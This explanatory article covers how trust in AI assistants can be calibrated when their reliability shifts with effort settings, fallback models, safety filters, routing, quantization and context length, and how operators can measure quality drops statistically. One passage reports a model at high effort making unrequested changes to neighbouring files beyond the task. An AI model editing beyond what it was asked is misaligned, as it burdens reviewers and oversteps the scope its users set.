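# Calibrating trust in AI systems whose reliability varies with operating conditions

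## What calibrated trust means when reliability changes

Calibrated trust is trust that matches an automated system's actual reliability. The idea comes from research on people who supervise machines, such as pilots, ships' crews and industrial plant operators. It is now also the most common way to describe the goal for people who act on an AI system's output. People will accept bad answers if they trust a system more than its record warrants, and waste time redoing good ones if they trust it less.

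Calibrating trust is simplest when a system's reliability is fixed, but the reliability of many AI systems varies. An assistant built on a large language model, a system trained on text that writes replies to users' requests, may handle a question well in the morning and badly in the afternoon. It may have spent less time reasoning, a weaker model may have taken over at a busy hour, or the conversation may have grown very long. An *operating condition* is any circumstance of a request, apart from the question itself, that can change the quality of the answer. A *degraded state* is a period or a request in which operating conditions make the system measurably less reliable than normal. People whose trust matches the system's normal reliability will trust it too much in a degraded state, unless they learn that the state has changed.

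### Reliability, trust and reliance

Reliability is a property of the system. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), following an international standard, defines it as how well an item performs as required over a set period and "under given conditions". The conditions matter most here, because a figure such as "95% right" means little unless we know the conditions under which it was measured.

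In *Trust in Automation*, a review whose definitions much later work has adopted, Lee and See (2004) define a person's trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the person is uncertain of the outcome and has something to lose. The agent can be a machine. This attitude rests on a belief about how reliable the system is and comes with a willingness to depend on it. The person can express that belief as a percentage, so trust can be compared with reliability.

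Reliance is whether the person then accepts, checks or rejects the output. Lee and See keep reliance separate from trust because other things also shape behaviour. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on. People also tend to take manual control if they are confident in their own skill, and otherwise to leave the machine running. A clerk with forty claims to clear by five o'clock may accept an answer they only half believe. How often people follow a system's advice is therefore a poor measure of trust, though researchers often use it as one. Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, note that studies use this same count to measure both calibrated trust and appropriate reliance, though the concepts differ.

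### Too much trust and too little

Over-trust is trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, and under-trust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust that falls short of them. Parasuraman and Riley had already named the corresponding behaviours in 1997, using *misuse* for relying on automation too much and *disuse* for neglecting or underusing it. Over-trust tends to lead to misuse, and under-trust to disuse.

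Lee and See give cases of both. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit. Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse to false alarms. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the dangerous condition is, so most of the alarms are false and people stop heeding them. A warning that an AI system is in a degraded state could fail in the same way.

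The Royal Majesty's crew may well have trusted the system about as much as it deserved on an ordinary day. Lee and See add two properties to calibration to describe this kind of error. *Resolution* is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large drop in capability produces only a small drop in trust. *Specificity* is how closely trust attaches to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. Trust with high temporal specificity changes as the system's capability fluctuates, while trust with low temporal specificity follows only long-term changes. A person's trust can therefore match a system's average reliability over a year and still be wrong on any given day.

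### A worked example

Suppose that a system is right 95% of the time normally and 80% of the time in a degraded state, and that the degraded state holds for 10% of requests. Its overall reliability is

$$0.9 \times 0.95 + 0.1 \times 0.80 = 0.935,$$

or 93.5%. Now take a user who has worked with the system for a long time, cannot tell which state it is in, and has come to trust it at exactly 93.5%.

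| State | Share of requests | Answers that are right | User's trust | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 90% | 95% | 93.5% | 1.5 points too low |
| Degraded | 10% | 80% | 93.5% | 13.5 points too high |
| All requests | 100% | 93.5% | 93.5% | none |

On average this user is perfectly calibrated. They trust the system slightly too little in the normal state, though not by enough to change most people's behaviour, and far too much in the degraded state. Out of 1,000 requests, 900 fall in the normal state and produce 45 wrong answers, while 100 fall in the degraded state and produce 20, so a tenth of the requests accounts for almost a third of the errors. The user expects only six or seven wrong answers from the 100 degraded requests. If they check only answers they think have less than a 90% chance of being right, they will check none, whereas a user who could see the state would check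 all 100 degraded answers.

For a user who cannot see the state, 93.5% is the correct probability that the next answer is right. Gopalan and Hu (2025) make the same point about weather forecasts in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, a survey of the mathematics. Two forecasters can put the chance of rain tomorrow at 60% and 30% and both be calibrated, because each averages over a different set of days. Experience does little to change the user's figure. Someone who sends 20 requests a week gets about two answers in the degraded state, and 64% of the time both will be right.

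In *Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, a position paper from the US Army Research Laboratory, Marusich, Files and colleagues call trustworthiness in this situation "a moving target". They argue that a person has to keep recalibrating, and observe that most studies of how trust changes have used systems with constant reliability. Trust also tends to lag behind changes in the system, so even a user who notices that it has degraded may adjust late.

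The example depends on someone being able to mark each answer right or wrong. Benk and Sokol argue that researchers have applied trust calibration well beyond the problems where this is possible. They imagine a hiker whose app correctly recommends the shorter of two paths. The path has no shelter, a storm breaks, and the hiker slips and is hurt. Knowing whether the app deserved trust on the path's length does little to help us judge whether the hiker decided well. Benk and Sokol accept trust calibration for well-defined problems, such as looking up a fact, reading a scan or detecting an obstacle. Their objection is stronger for an assistant that helps someone choose a career or plan a business. Its help can still get worse under some conditions, but "80% right" has no clear meaning for such tasks.

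### When the system states its own confidence

A user might do better than the average if each answer came with a dependable figure for how likely it is to be right. *Stated confidence* is how sure the system says it is, in words or as a number. *Confidence calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. It is a property of the system's output, whereas calibrated trust is a property of the person. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, illustrate it as follows:

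- Of 100 answers with a stated confidence of 80%, 80 are right: the system is calibrated at that level.
- If only 65 of the 100 were right, the system would be overconfident by 15 points.

The usual summary measure is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts answers into bins by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin weight in proportion to its size:

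$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, $M$ the number of bins, $|B_m|$ the number of answers in bin $m$, and acc and conf are the accuracy and the average confidence in that bin. A perfectly calibrated system scores zero.

- A system gives 60 answers at 90% confidence, of which 48 (80%) are right, and 40 answers at 60% confidence, of which 26 (65%) are right.
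- The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

Because the ECE is an average, a large gap in a small bin barely changes it. The tutorial *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) suggests also checking the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, in risk-averse applications.

Neither measure detects the problem in the worked example, because both group answers by confidence rather than by operating state. If the system attaches "93.5% sure" to every answer, all the answers fall into one bin where confidence and accuracy are both 93.5%, so the expected and maximum errors are both zero. Grouping the same answers by operating state gives gaps of 0.015 and 0.135, with a weighted average of 0.9 × 0.015 + 0.1 × 0.135 = 0.027. Even this average understates the problem, since half of it comes from a gap of 13.5 percentage points on a tenth of the requests.

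Gopalan and Hu illustrate the same weakness with a medical example, in which a predictor of disease risk can be calibrated over the whole population but badly miscalibrated for a small group of patients with a certain history. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced a remedy called *multicalibration*, which requires predictions to be calibrated within each of many subgroups as well as overall. The work was motivated by fairness between groups of people, but requests that share an operating condition can also form a group. In the worked example, a multicalibrated system would average 95% confidence on its normal answers and 80% on its degraded ones, which requires some information about which state it is in.

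Even when a system is well calibrated, its confidence may not show which answers are wrong. *Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the extreme case of a system that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. This system has perfect calibration but no discrimination. The common measure of discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC). *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) defines AUC as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

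- Two right answers have confidence 0.9 and 0.7, and two wrong answers have 0.8 and 0.5.
- In three of the four right–wrong pairs the right answer has the higher confidence, so the AUC is 0.75.

In the worked example, a system that assigns 95% confidence to every answer in the normal state and 80% to every answer in the degraded state reaches an AUC of only about 0.61, counting ties as half. Knowing the state therefore corrects the calibration but helps only a little in finding individual errors, 45 of which occur in the normal state.

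Yona and colleagues report that confidence signals from language models typically reach an AUC between 0.70 and 0.85 on factual questions. In their simulation, a well-calibrated model with an AUC of 0.71 initially gets 25% of questions wrong. To cut the error rate to 5% by declining to answer when unsure, it has to withhold 52% of its correct answers.

### Who can see what

The people involved know different amounts about the operating conditions. The *provider* is the company that runs the model and controls its settings. The *operator* is the person or organisation that deploys or supervises the system for a task, and the *user* receives the output and decides whether to act on it. For example, an insurer's claims staff might use an AI assistant. The provider can see which model answered each request and how much reasoning the settings allowed. The insurer knows the task, and knows that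 a mistake about a payout costs far more than one about office hours, but it knows only what the provider discloses about the settings. The claims handler sees only the text of the answer, and a customer might see only a letter drafted from it.

One person can fill two of these roles. A pilot supervises the autopilot and also acts on its output, so research on aviation and driving often calls the person at the controls the "operator". Someone who subscribes to a chatbot at home has no operator in between, and has to judge alone how much the task matters and how well the system is working.

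A language model's ordinary explanations can leave out usable information the model has about its own errors. Steyvers and colleagues showed 122 people questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The models' internal confidence, which the participants could not see, separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78. The participants' judgments had an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60, barely better than guessing. The models date from 2022 to 2024 and most participants had no expertise in the subjects, so the exact figures may not carry over to current systems or to specialists.

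Designers and managers contribute to such failures when they automate a function and introduce it without due regard for the effect on the people who must work with it, which Parasuraman and Riley called *abuse* of automation. Those people are then left with whatever tasks the machine doesn't do. A provider that lowers the quality of its answers at busy hours without telling anyone comes close to abuse in this sense, because users must detect a change that only the provider can see directly.

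## Which conditions change the quality of an AI system's answers

A language model writes its answer in *tokens*, short pieces of text, and computes each token from its *weights*, billions of numbers that stay fixed after training. Answers can get worse because different weights produced them, the model spent fewer tokens working on them, the hardware did the arithmetic less exactly, or the model received different text along with the question. Users who notice a decline often suspect busy servers, but load is one of the least documented possible causes.

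### Reasoning effort

Reasoning effort controls how much a model thinks before and while it answers. Lowering it does not change the model's weights. *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (Hallie, 2026) explains that the model receives the effort level as part of the request, and that Anthropic has trained its Claude models to work differently at each level. At a higher level, Claude reads more files, runs more tests and checks more of its work before it replies. In Hallie's illustration, the higher level produces about seven times as many tokens for the same prompt.

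Some systems instead cap the number of tokens a model can use for thinking. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI research agents, distinguishes this cap from an effort setting, which controls the depth of reasoning. At a low effort setting, the model can still think at some length about a hard problem. It may also skip thinking on simpler problems, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud service. A separate limit on total output cuts the answer off when the model reaches it, which is easy to notice.

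Effort can fall without anyone choosing a lower level. According to Anthropic's *Effort*, a page of developer documentation, Claude Opus 5 runs at "high" by default and its successor, Opus 5.5, at "medium". So a developer who never set the level moves from "high" to "medium" just by changing the model's name. The same level can also produce different amounts of thinking on different models, as "high" does on Claude Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5. The developer can look this up, but a customer using the finished product sees neither the setting nor the change unless the developer displays it.

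Low-effort answers may be hard to recognize from their text. Martin (2026), in *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform*, describes a model that answers from the first search result instead of the third and skips a check it would normally run, so that "the answer looks finished, but it's built on partial information". Anthropic tells users to look for missed instructions and long tasks that stop before they are finished, but neither sign would reveal a wrong fact taken from the first search result.

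### Accuracy at each level of effort

Providers have begun to publish scores at several levels of effort. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety and performance report for that model family, presents results as curves over effort instead of single scores. Martin gives figures for two of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 adds results on CursorBench, a coding test that the software company Cursor ran independently. All Things How lists scores for the older Claude Opus 4.7. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 questions that even specialists find hard, and FrontierCode Diamond consists of the 50 hardest tasks in a coding benchmark.

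| Model and benchmark | Lower effort | Maximum effort | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, FrontierCode Diamond | 11.5% (low) | 30.9% | Martin |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Humanity's Last Exam | 43.0% (low) | 54.7% | All Things How |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | about 53% (low) | about 61% | Martin |
| Claude Fable 5.1, CursorBench | 68.0% (medium) | 73.4% | Anthropic |

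The running example assumes a drop of 15 percentage points in the degraded state. Fable 5's drop on FrontierCode Diamond is larger, and the other three drops are smaller. But these tests are very hard, and an assistant that is right 95% of the time is mostly handling easier work, where low effort may reduce accuracy less.

Most of the gain from raising effort comes at the lower levels. Opus 4.7 scored 43.0%, 48.4%, 53.2%, 55.4% and 54.7% from the lowest of its five effort levels to the highest, so the third level already delivers more than four fifths of the improvement. On Fable 5.1, the last step up to maximum effort costs 46% more and adds about half a point on Humanity's Last Exam, which is too small to distinguish from run-to-run noise. A drop from "max" to "high" may therefore make no noticeable difference to a user, while a drop from "high" to "low" may matter a good deal.

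### When more effort makes no difference, or does harm

On some tasks, more effort doesn't improve accuracy. Saxton (2026), in *Effort is not a difficulty setting*, gave a mid-tier model a program with eight planted faults and a set of ten maths problems, with three runs of each at low, medium and high effort. All 18 runs got full marks, but high effort took roughly 50% longer than low effort on the program and 33% longer on the maths. Saxton concedes that the test can't show where effort helps, because any task small enough to mark exactly was one the model could already do at low effort. Martin reports a similar result on a larger scale. On LegalBench, a benchmark of legal questions, a set of cost-saving measures that included low effort cut thinking tokens by about 84% and changed accuracy by less than a point.

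Saxton also cites a FutureSearch study of more than 150 web research tasks, in which three of the four leading models scored the same or worse at higher effort. According to FutureSearch, this is because the hard part was finding the information, and longer deliberation doesn't help with that.

Scores can also fall as effort rises. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 delivers near-Fable 5 performance* reports two benchmarks on which Opus 5 did slightly worse at the highest effort level than at the one below. Fable 5.1's score on FrontierCode peaks at medium effort, which Anthropic attributes to the benchmark counting any change to a file outside the task as a failure, even a helpful one. At higher effort the model solves more tasks correctly, but it also makes small unrequested additions, such as a comment in a neighbouring file. According to Cheng-Yuan Lee, who developed the benchmark,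 Opus 5 fixed a bug at low effort by changing one character, but at the second-highest level it also rewrote 34 lines of surrounding code.

Whether that is a decline in quality depends on the job. A maintainer who has to review every changed line would say it is, while someone who only wants the bug fixed might not care. An operator has to decide what counts as a right answer before calling low or high effort a degraded state.

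Anthropic's staff also say that too much effort can make the answer itself worse. Martin writes that over-thinking "can degrade answer quality", and Hallie writes that Anthropic watches for it during training. In its course for users, Anthropic warns that the model may reach a correct answer, keep checking, and then abandon it. None of them says how often this happens, so the warnings justify testing high effort on one's own tasks but not yet avoiding it.

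### Safety filters and fallback models

A *fallback model* is a different, usually weaker, model that answers when the usual one is unavailable, over its limit or withheld. Switching to it changes the weights, and so the knowledge stored in them. Raising the effort level can't always make up the difference. Hallie reports that the largest Claude model finished long jobs that smaller ones could not complete at any effort level.

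One kind of fallback occurs when a safety filter sends a request to a different model. Anthropic runs *classifiers*, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests, alongside its most capable public models. When a classifier detects a restricted biology task on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic sends the request to Opus 5, which can give a malicious user less help. Anthropic sets these filters cautiously and acknowledges that harmless technical work sometimes triggers them. According to WaveSpeedAI, a vendor of access to AI models, Anthropic says this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Toxicologists and security engineers will presumably see it far more often than that, and most other people almost never.

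The filters check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger one. In Claude's apps, Anthropic then keeps the conversation on the weaker model until the user switches back. One flagged request can therefore lower the quality of answers for a whole afternoon, including answers to questions that no filter would have stopped.

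Whether users can tell that a request has fallen back to another model depends on the product. Claude's apps show a notice and label the answer with the model that wrote it. Developers who build on Claude have to turn fallback on and, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, can name the substitute model in the request. In Cursor's code editor, a request that has fallen back still appears as Fable 5, according to a reply in the forum thread *Is there any indication within Cursor when Fable 5 falls back*, though the usage records show the switch. When a GPT-5.6 request is blocked, OpenAI lets users of ChatGPT and its coding tool choose whether to retry on a less capable model, so they know when they have changed models.

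The cost in accuracy is harder to establish. Anthropic has tested Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks switched on and found "minor regressions on several dimensions", but that test measured conduct, such as cooperation with misuse, and not correct answers. The gap between the usual model and a weaker one on the same benchmark gives a rough idea:

| Benchmark | Usual model | Weaker model | Gap in points |
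|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (technical work at a command line) | Fable 5.1: 55.8 | Opus 5: 52.3 | 3.5 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (scientific workflows) | Fable 5.1: 52.6 | Opus 5: 29.0 | 23.6 |
| Frontier-Bench v0.1 (coding at a command line) | Opus 5: 43.3 | Opus 4.8: 21.1 | 22.2 |
| HealthBench Professional (clinicians' questions) | GPT-5.6 Sol: 60.5 | GPT-5.6 Luna: 55.7 | 4.8 |

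The same two models score almost equally on one benchmark and very differently on another, so an operator can't assume that fallback will lower quality by the same amount on every task. These averages also cover whole benchmarks, whereas filters act on particular subjects.

Another comparison better isolates the effect of the filters. Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offers only to vetted customers, has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but looser safeguards. It scored 60.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, while Fable scored 55.8%. The gap is roughly twice its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in safeguards is the obvious candidate explanation.

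Upgrading the model can also cause problems. Martin describes moving a customer-support assistant from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5 with prompts written for older models. One prompt told the model to reason in a scratchpad, which conflicted with its built-in thinking, and on three tickets the model wrote out a command in its reasoning but never ran it. Cleaning up the prompts raised accuracy by about two points.

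### Usage limits and automatic routing

Providers also limit how much a customer can use their best models. Under OpenAI's published rules for GPT-5.5, Plus and Go subscribers could send 160 messages every three hours, after which their chats switched to a "mini" version of the model until the limit reset. The limit for free users could vary with factors including "system conditions". Load can therefore affect the quality of answers, because a free user may lose access to the better model sooner at a busy time.

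The rules for which model a user gets change often. OpenAI announced on 9 September 2026 that Plus and Pro subscribers would no longer drop to a smaller voice model when they reached their limit. GPT-6 has since begun to replace the earlier models in ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* says that some accounts may not have it yet. Two colleagues using ChatGPT may therefore get answers from different models.

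A *router* chooses a model for each request, as in ChatGPT's "Auto" mode. OpenAI gives companies a setting that sends Auto's harder requests to a smaller reasoning model, Thinking mini, instead of the full one. An administrator can therefore change which model answers these requests for every employee who leaves the menu on Auto. Employees can still select the full model themselves, but they need a reason to consider doing so.

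How much answer quality drops when a system routes requests to a smaller model depends partly on the instructions that model gets. In one of Martin's tests, a support assistant running on Opus 5 at low effort handled 98.9% of its training tickets correctly. Switching to the smaller Sonnet 5 lowered this to 88.9%, and adding rules to the prompt brought it back to 98.9%. On 14 fresh tickets, the final version scored 90.5%, against 78.6% for the original, more expensive setup. The margin means little with so few tickets, but the result suggests that a cheaper model need not give worse answers on routine work if someone has prepared it for the job.

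### Numerical precision and different hosts

*Quantization* means storing a model's weights, and sometimes its intermediate results, with fewer digits. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, 70 at 8 bits and 35 at 4 bits. The smaller versions run on fewer chips and usually faster, but the weights have to be rounded. If the available values are evenly spaced from −1 to 1, a weight of 0.300 becomes about 0.302 at 8 bits, which allow 256 values, and about 0.333 at 4 bits, which allow only 16. Practical methods use better spacing, but they still round billions of weights, and the errors can add up to a different answer.

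Moderate quantization has little measured effect on accuracy. In 2024, Kurtić, Marques and colleagues ran more than half a million evaluations of quantized Llama 3.1 models. An 8-bit floating-point format lost essentially no accuracy, and a well-tuned 8-bit integer format lost 1 to 3%. Rounding only the weights to 4 bits also worked well. Quantization is therefore unlikely to explain a dramatic drop in quality unless the host used a more extreme setting or did it badly. Users usually can't see which format produced an answer.

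The choice of host matters most for *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run. Two companies can offer the same model with different precision, software, instruction templates and limits. In August 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis compared hosts of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b on problems from a mathematics competition. The model scored about 93% on several hosts and 80% on Microsoft's Azure. Microsoft traced its result to old serving software that ignored the requested effort level, so customers who asked for high effort got medium without an error message. Microsoft has since fixed the fault, so the gap isn't evidence of how Azure performs today.

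### Long, shortened and summarised context

A model's *context* is all the text it receives with a request, including instructions, earlier messages, files and tool results. As a conversation grows, the model has to find the relevant sentence among more text. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) says that an overfull context "distracts the model" and prompts unnecessary reasoning.

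Modarressi and colleagues measured the effect of text length in 2025 with a test called NoLiMa. They hid a fact in a text and asked a question that shared almost no words with it, so the model couldn't find the fact by matching words. GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, was right 99.3% of the time with short texts and 69.7% with texts of 32,000 tokens. Current models can handle far longer texts. Fable 5.1 scored 87.6% on ProgramBench, in which a model rebuilds whole programs and some runs fill a context of a million tokens. This result shows that a long context need not severely impair a model, but the size of the loss is unknown because nobody ran the same tasks in a short context.

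Software also shortens the context to save space and money. OpenAI's agents keep at most 10,000 tokens from each tool's output unless the model requests a different limit, so the model may see only part of a long log file. *Compaction* replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary. If a user said in the third message that a customer was allergic to penicillin and the summary omits it, the model no longer has that fact. Products often show a notice when they compact a conversation, but users rarely see what the summary left out.

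### Do providers lower quality at busy times?

A provider could deliberately lower the quality of some answers. Engineers have published designs for *load-adaptive serving*, in which a system switches some requests to faster, less accurate models when demand exceeds capacity.

Suppose a company has ten servers. Each can run a large model that is right 95% of the time and answers 10 requests a second, or a small model that is right 80% of the time and answers 40. With the large model everywhere, the company can answer 100 requests a second. At a peak, 160 arrive. If it switches two servers to the small model, capacity becomes

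$$8 \times 10 + 2 \times 40 = 160,$$

and every request gets an answer. Half of the answers now come from the small model, so accuracy at the peak falls to 87.5%. If a fifth of all requests arrive at such peaks, a tenth of all requests go to the small model, which is exactly the degraded state of the running example.

Proteus, a system that Ahmad, Guan and colleagues published in 2024, does this for many models and several kinds of chip at once. An optimisation program uses measurements of each model version's speed and accuracy on each chip to set which version runs where and how many requests it gets. The program maximises average accuracy while keeping up with demand, and reruns as demand changes. In the published tests, Proteus lost as little as a third as much accuracy as other schemes, and between a tenth and half as many requests timed out.

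There is a good case for switching to the small model when a company can't add hardware, since otherwise 60 of every 160 requests in the example would have to wait or fail. But a user at peak demand has an even chance of getting the small model, and won't know which model answered unless the interface shows it.

Large commercial assistants are suspected of doing something similar, but this is unconfirmed. In its account of GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it routes requests by location, available capacity and type of chip, with the stated aim of preserving the model's intelligence. It also describes a small "draft" model that proposes tokens for the main model to check, which speeds up the answer without handing it over to the weaker model. OpenAI mentions no reduction in quality at busy times, but it doesn't promise to avoid one.

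In a September 2025 postmortem, Anthropic stated that it never reduces model quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and blamed infrastructure bugs for the poor answers users had reported. One bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer contexts. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first, but the share reached 16% in the worst hour after a routine change to load balancing. Users whose requests had gone to the wrong servers were likely to be sent there again. From outside, a user can't tell a fault of this kind from a deliberate cut in quality.

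After further complaints in spring 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three product changes and said "We never intentionally degrade our models". Less than two months later, Anthropic deliberately weakened some answers for safety, not because of load. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June, it limited the model's help with developing advanced AI systems. Fortune (2026) reported that the restriction was "not visible to the user" and that Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics objected that a tool should either do what a person asks or tell them that it won't. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 records a change on 11 June, two days after the card's release, and such requests now go to an Opus model.

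Anthropic's denial about load is believable, and no public evidence contradicts it, but load is only one possible cause of changes in quality. An operator who takes the denial as a promise of constant quality would miss changed defaults, fallbacks, bugs and safety restrictions.

### A table for operators

The effects below are published figures from the tests and incidents above, and most come from tasks harder than an ordinary office question. The last column has room for the operator's own accuracy in the normal and degraded states and the share of requests affected.

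| Condition | Trigger | What the user can see | Published effect | On our task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower reasoning effort | Someone picks a lower level, or a new model has a lower default | The setting, if the product shows it | From no difference to 19 points; sometimes a gain | |
| Output limit | The answer reaches its maximum length | Text that stops midway | None found | |
| Safety fallback | A filter flags something the model has read | A notice in Claude's apps; nothing in Cursor's editor | Gaps of 3.5 to 24 points between models | |
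| Usage-limit fallback | The user reaches a message limit | Depends on the product | About 5 points between the largest and smallest GPT-5.6 on clinicians' questions | |
| Automatic routing | The router's choice or an administrator's setting | The model's name, if the product shows it | 10 points in one support test, recovered with a better prompt | |
| Lower numerical precision | The host compresses the model | Usually nothing | 0 to 3% at 8 bits | |
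| Different host | The developer or a reseller changes supplier | The host's name at most | 13 points in one comparison, since corrected | |
| Long or compacted context | A long conversation, large files or a summary | The length, and sometimes a notice | 30 points at 32,000 tokens on a 2024 model | |
| Load-adaptive serving | Demand exceeds capacity | Nothing, unless the product shows it | None found for commercial assistants | |

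## Measuring quality in each condition and detecting a drop

An operator can measure how much a condition lowers quality on their own work by running the same tasks under each condition and marking the answers. The insurer's staff, for instance, might collect several hundred past questions with agreed answers and put them to the assistant at high effort and again at low effort, keeping the model version, instructions and attached files the same. This works for conditions the operator can set, such as effort, model and context length. Only the provider controls routing and server state, so the operator has to monitor the live service to detect a drop in quality from those.

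### How many tasks a comparison needs

Accuracy on a sample of tasks depends partly on luck, so a comparison can show a gap where none exists or miss a real one. Two conventional settings limit these errors. *Significance* of 5% means that the test reports a difference in 5% of cases where there is none. *Power* of 80% means that it detects a real difference of a chosen size 80% of the time. If each condition gets its own random set of tasks, the number of tasks per condition is roughly

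$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two accuracies. At 5% significance and 80% power the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is about 7.85.

- A fall from 95% to 80% needs 7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.16) / 0.15², or about 73 tasks per condition.
- A fall from 80% to 77% needs 7.85 × (0.16 + 0.1771) / 0.03², or about 2,940 tasks per condition.

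An operator could measure the drop in the running example in an afternoon, but few organisations have the 5,880 marked tasks needed to detect a three-point fall.

Using the same tasks in both conditions makes the smaller fall easier to find. Most tasks come out the same way both times, and only those that change outcome say anything about the difference. If $d$ is the share of tasks that change, the formula becomes

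$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{d - (p_1 - p_2)^2}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

With 8% of tasks changing outcome, a fall from 80% to 77% needs about 690 tasks, each run once in each condition.

Suppose the insurer runs 700 tasks. At low effort, 38 go from right to wrong, 18 go from wrong to right, and the other 644 stay the same. McNemar's test, the usual test for paired right-or-wrong results, uses only the 56 tasks that changed. A fair coin tossed 56 times would split at least as unevenly as 38 to 18 about 1% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The estimated fall in accuracy is 2.9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 4.9, so the insurer now knows that low effort reduces accuracy, but not precisely by how much.

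The 8% is an assumption, and it may be optimistic. Kotawala (2026) compared 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* and found that pairing cut the number of tasks needed by a median factor of 2.15, about half the saving in this example. Two settings of one model may well agree more often than two different models. But language models choose their words partly at random, and Chandrahas (2026) notes in *evalci* that one model's results can differ between runs by more than the reported gap between two models.

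An operator can check the assumption by running the normal condition twice. Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) includes such a test, in which any difference between the runs must be noise. If 12% of tasks change outcome between two identical runs, the insurer should plan for at least 1,040 tasks. Kotawala also warns that common calculators can lead users to plan for too few tasks. For a fall from 65% to 60%, applying the textbook correction for pairing to the output of three of the five tools and formulas tested gives 515 paired tasks instead of 1,028.

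### Repeated runs and the choice of tasks

Running each task several times averages out the randomness in the answers, but not the randomness in which tasks are in the set. Suppose the variance of the paired difference is 0.09, of which 0.08 comes from randomness between runs and 0.01 from real differences between tasks. Detecting a three-point drop then takes 785 tasks with one run per condition. Five runs per condition reduce the variance from randomness between runs to 0.016, so 227 tasks are enough. The total number of runs rises from 1,570 to 2,270, so this is worthwhile where marked tasks are scarce and runs are cheap. In an example from Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites, extra answers per question cut the smallest detectable gap from 13.2% to 7.5%.

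A model that gets one wording of a question wrong will probably get the others wrong too, so counting ten rewordings as ten independent tasks makes the confidence interval too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. The usual remedy is to compute the interval by resampling whole questions, each with all its rewordings.

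Task difficulty also matters. Adding more tasks as easy as Saxton's, which the model passed at every effort level, would not help detect a drop. Tasks near the limit of what the model can do are better for this because their outcomes change more readily, but they also exaggerate the drop. To measure the drop on ordinary work, an operator needs a second set of tasks drawn at random from real requests.

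### Watching a live service

For conditions the operator can't set, the simplest method is to run fixed prompts on a schedule. Marginlab runs 50 programming tasks a day through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and flags significant drops. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, accuracy has to change by about 13.8 points in a single day to count as significant. The threshold falls to 4.8 points with a week's 350 results and 2.3 points with a month's 1,400. A three-point drop would therefore show up only in the monthly figure, and it might be over by then.

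Cost limits how much anyone tests. DailyBench, a volunteer-scale project, tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because the tests cost $5 a day.

Testing every day also produces false alarms. If nothing has changed and an operator runs an independent test at 5% significance each day, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) simulated a common industry practice, a rolling test repeated after every new observation. The test raised alarms on 75% of streams in which nothing changed.

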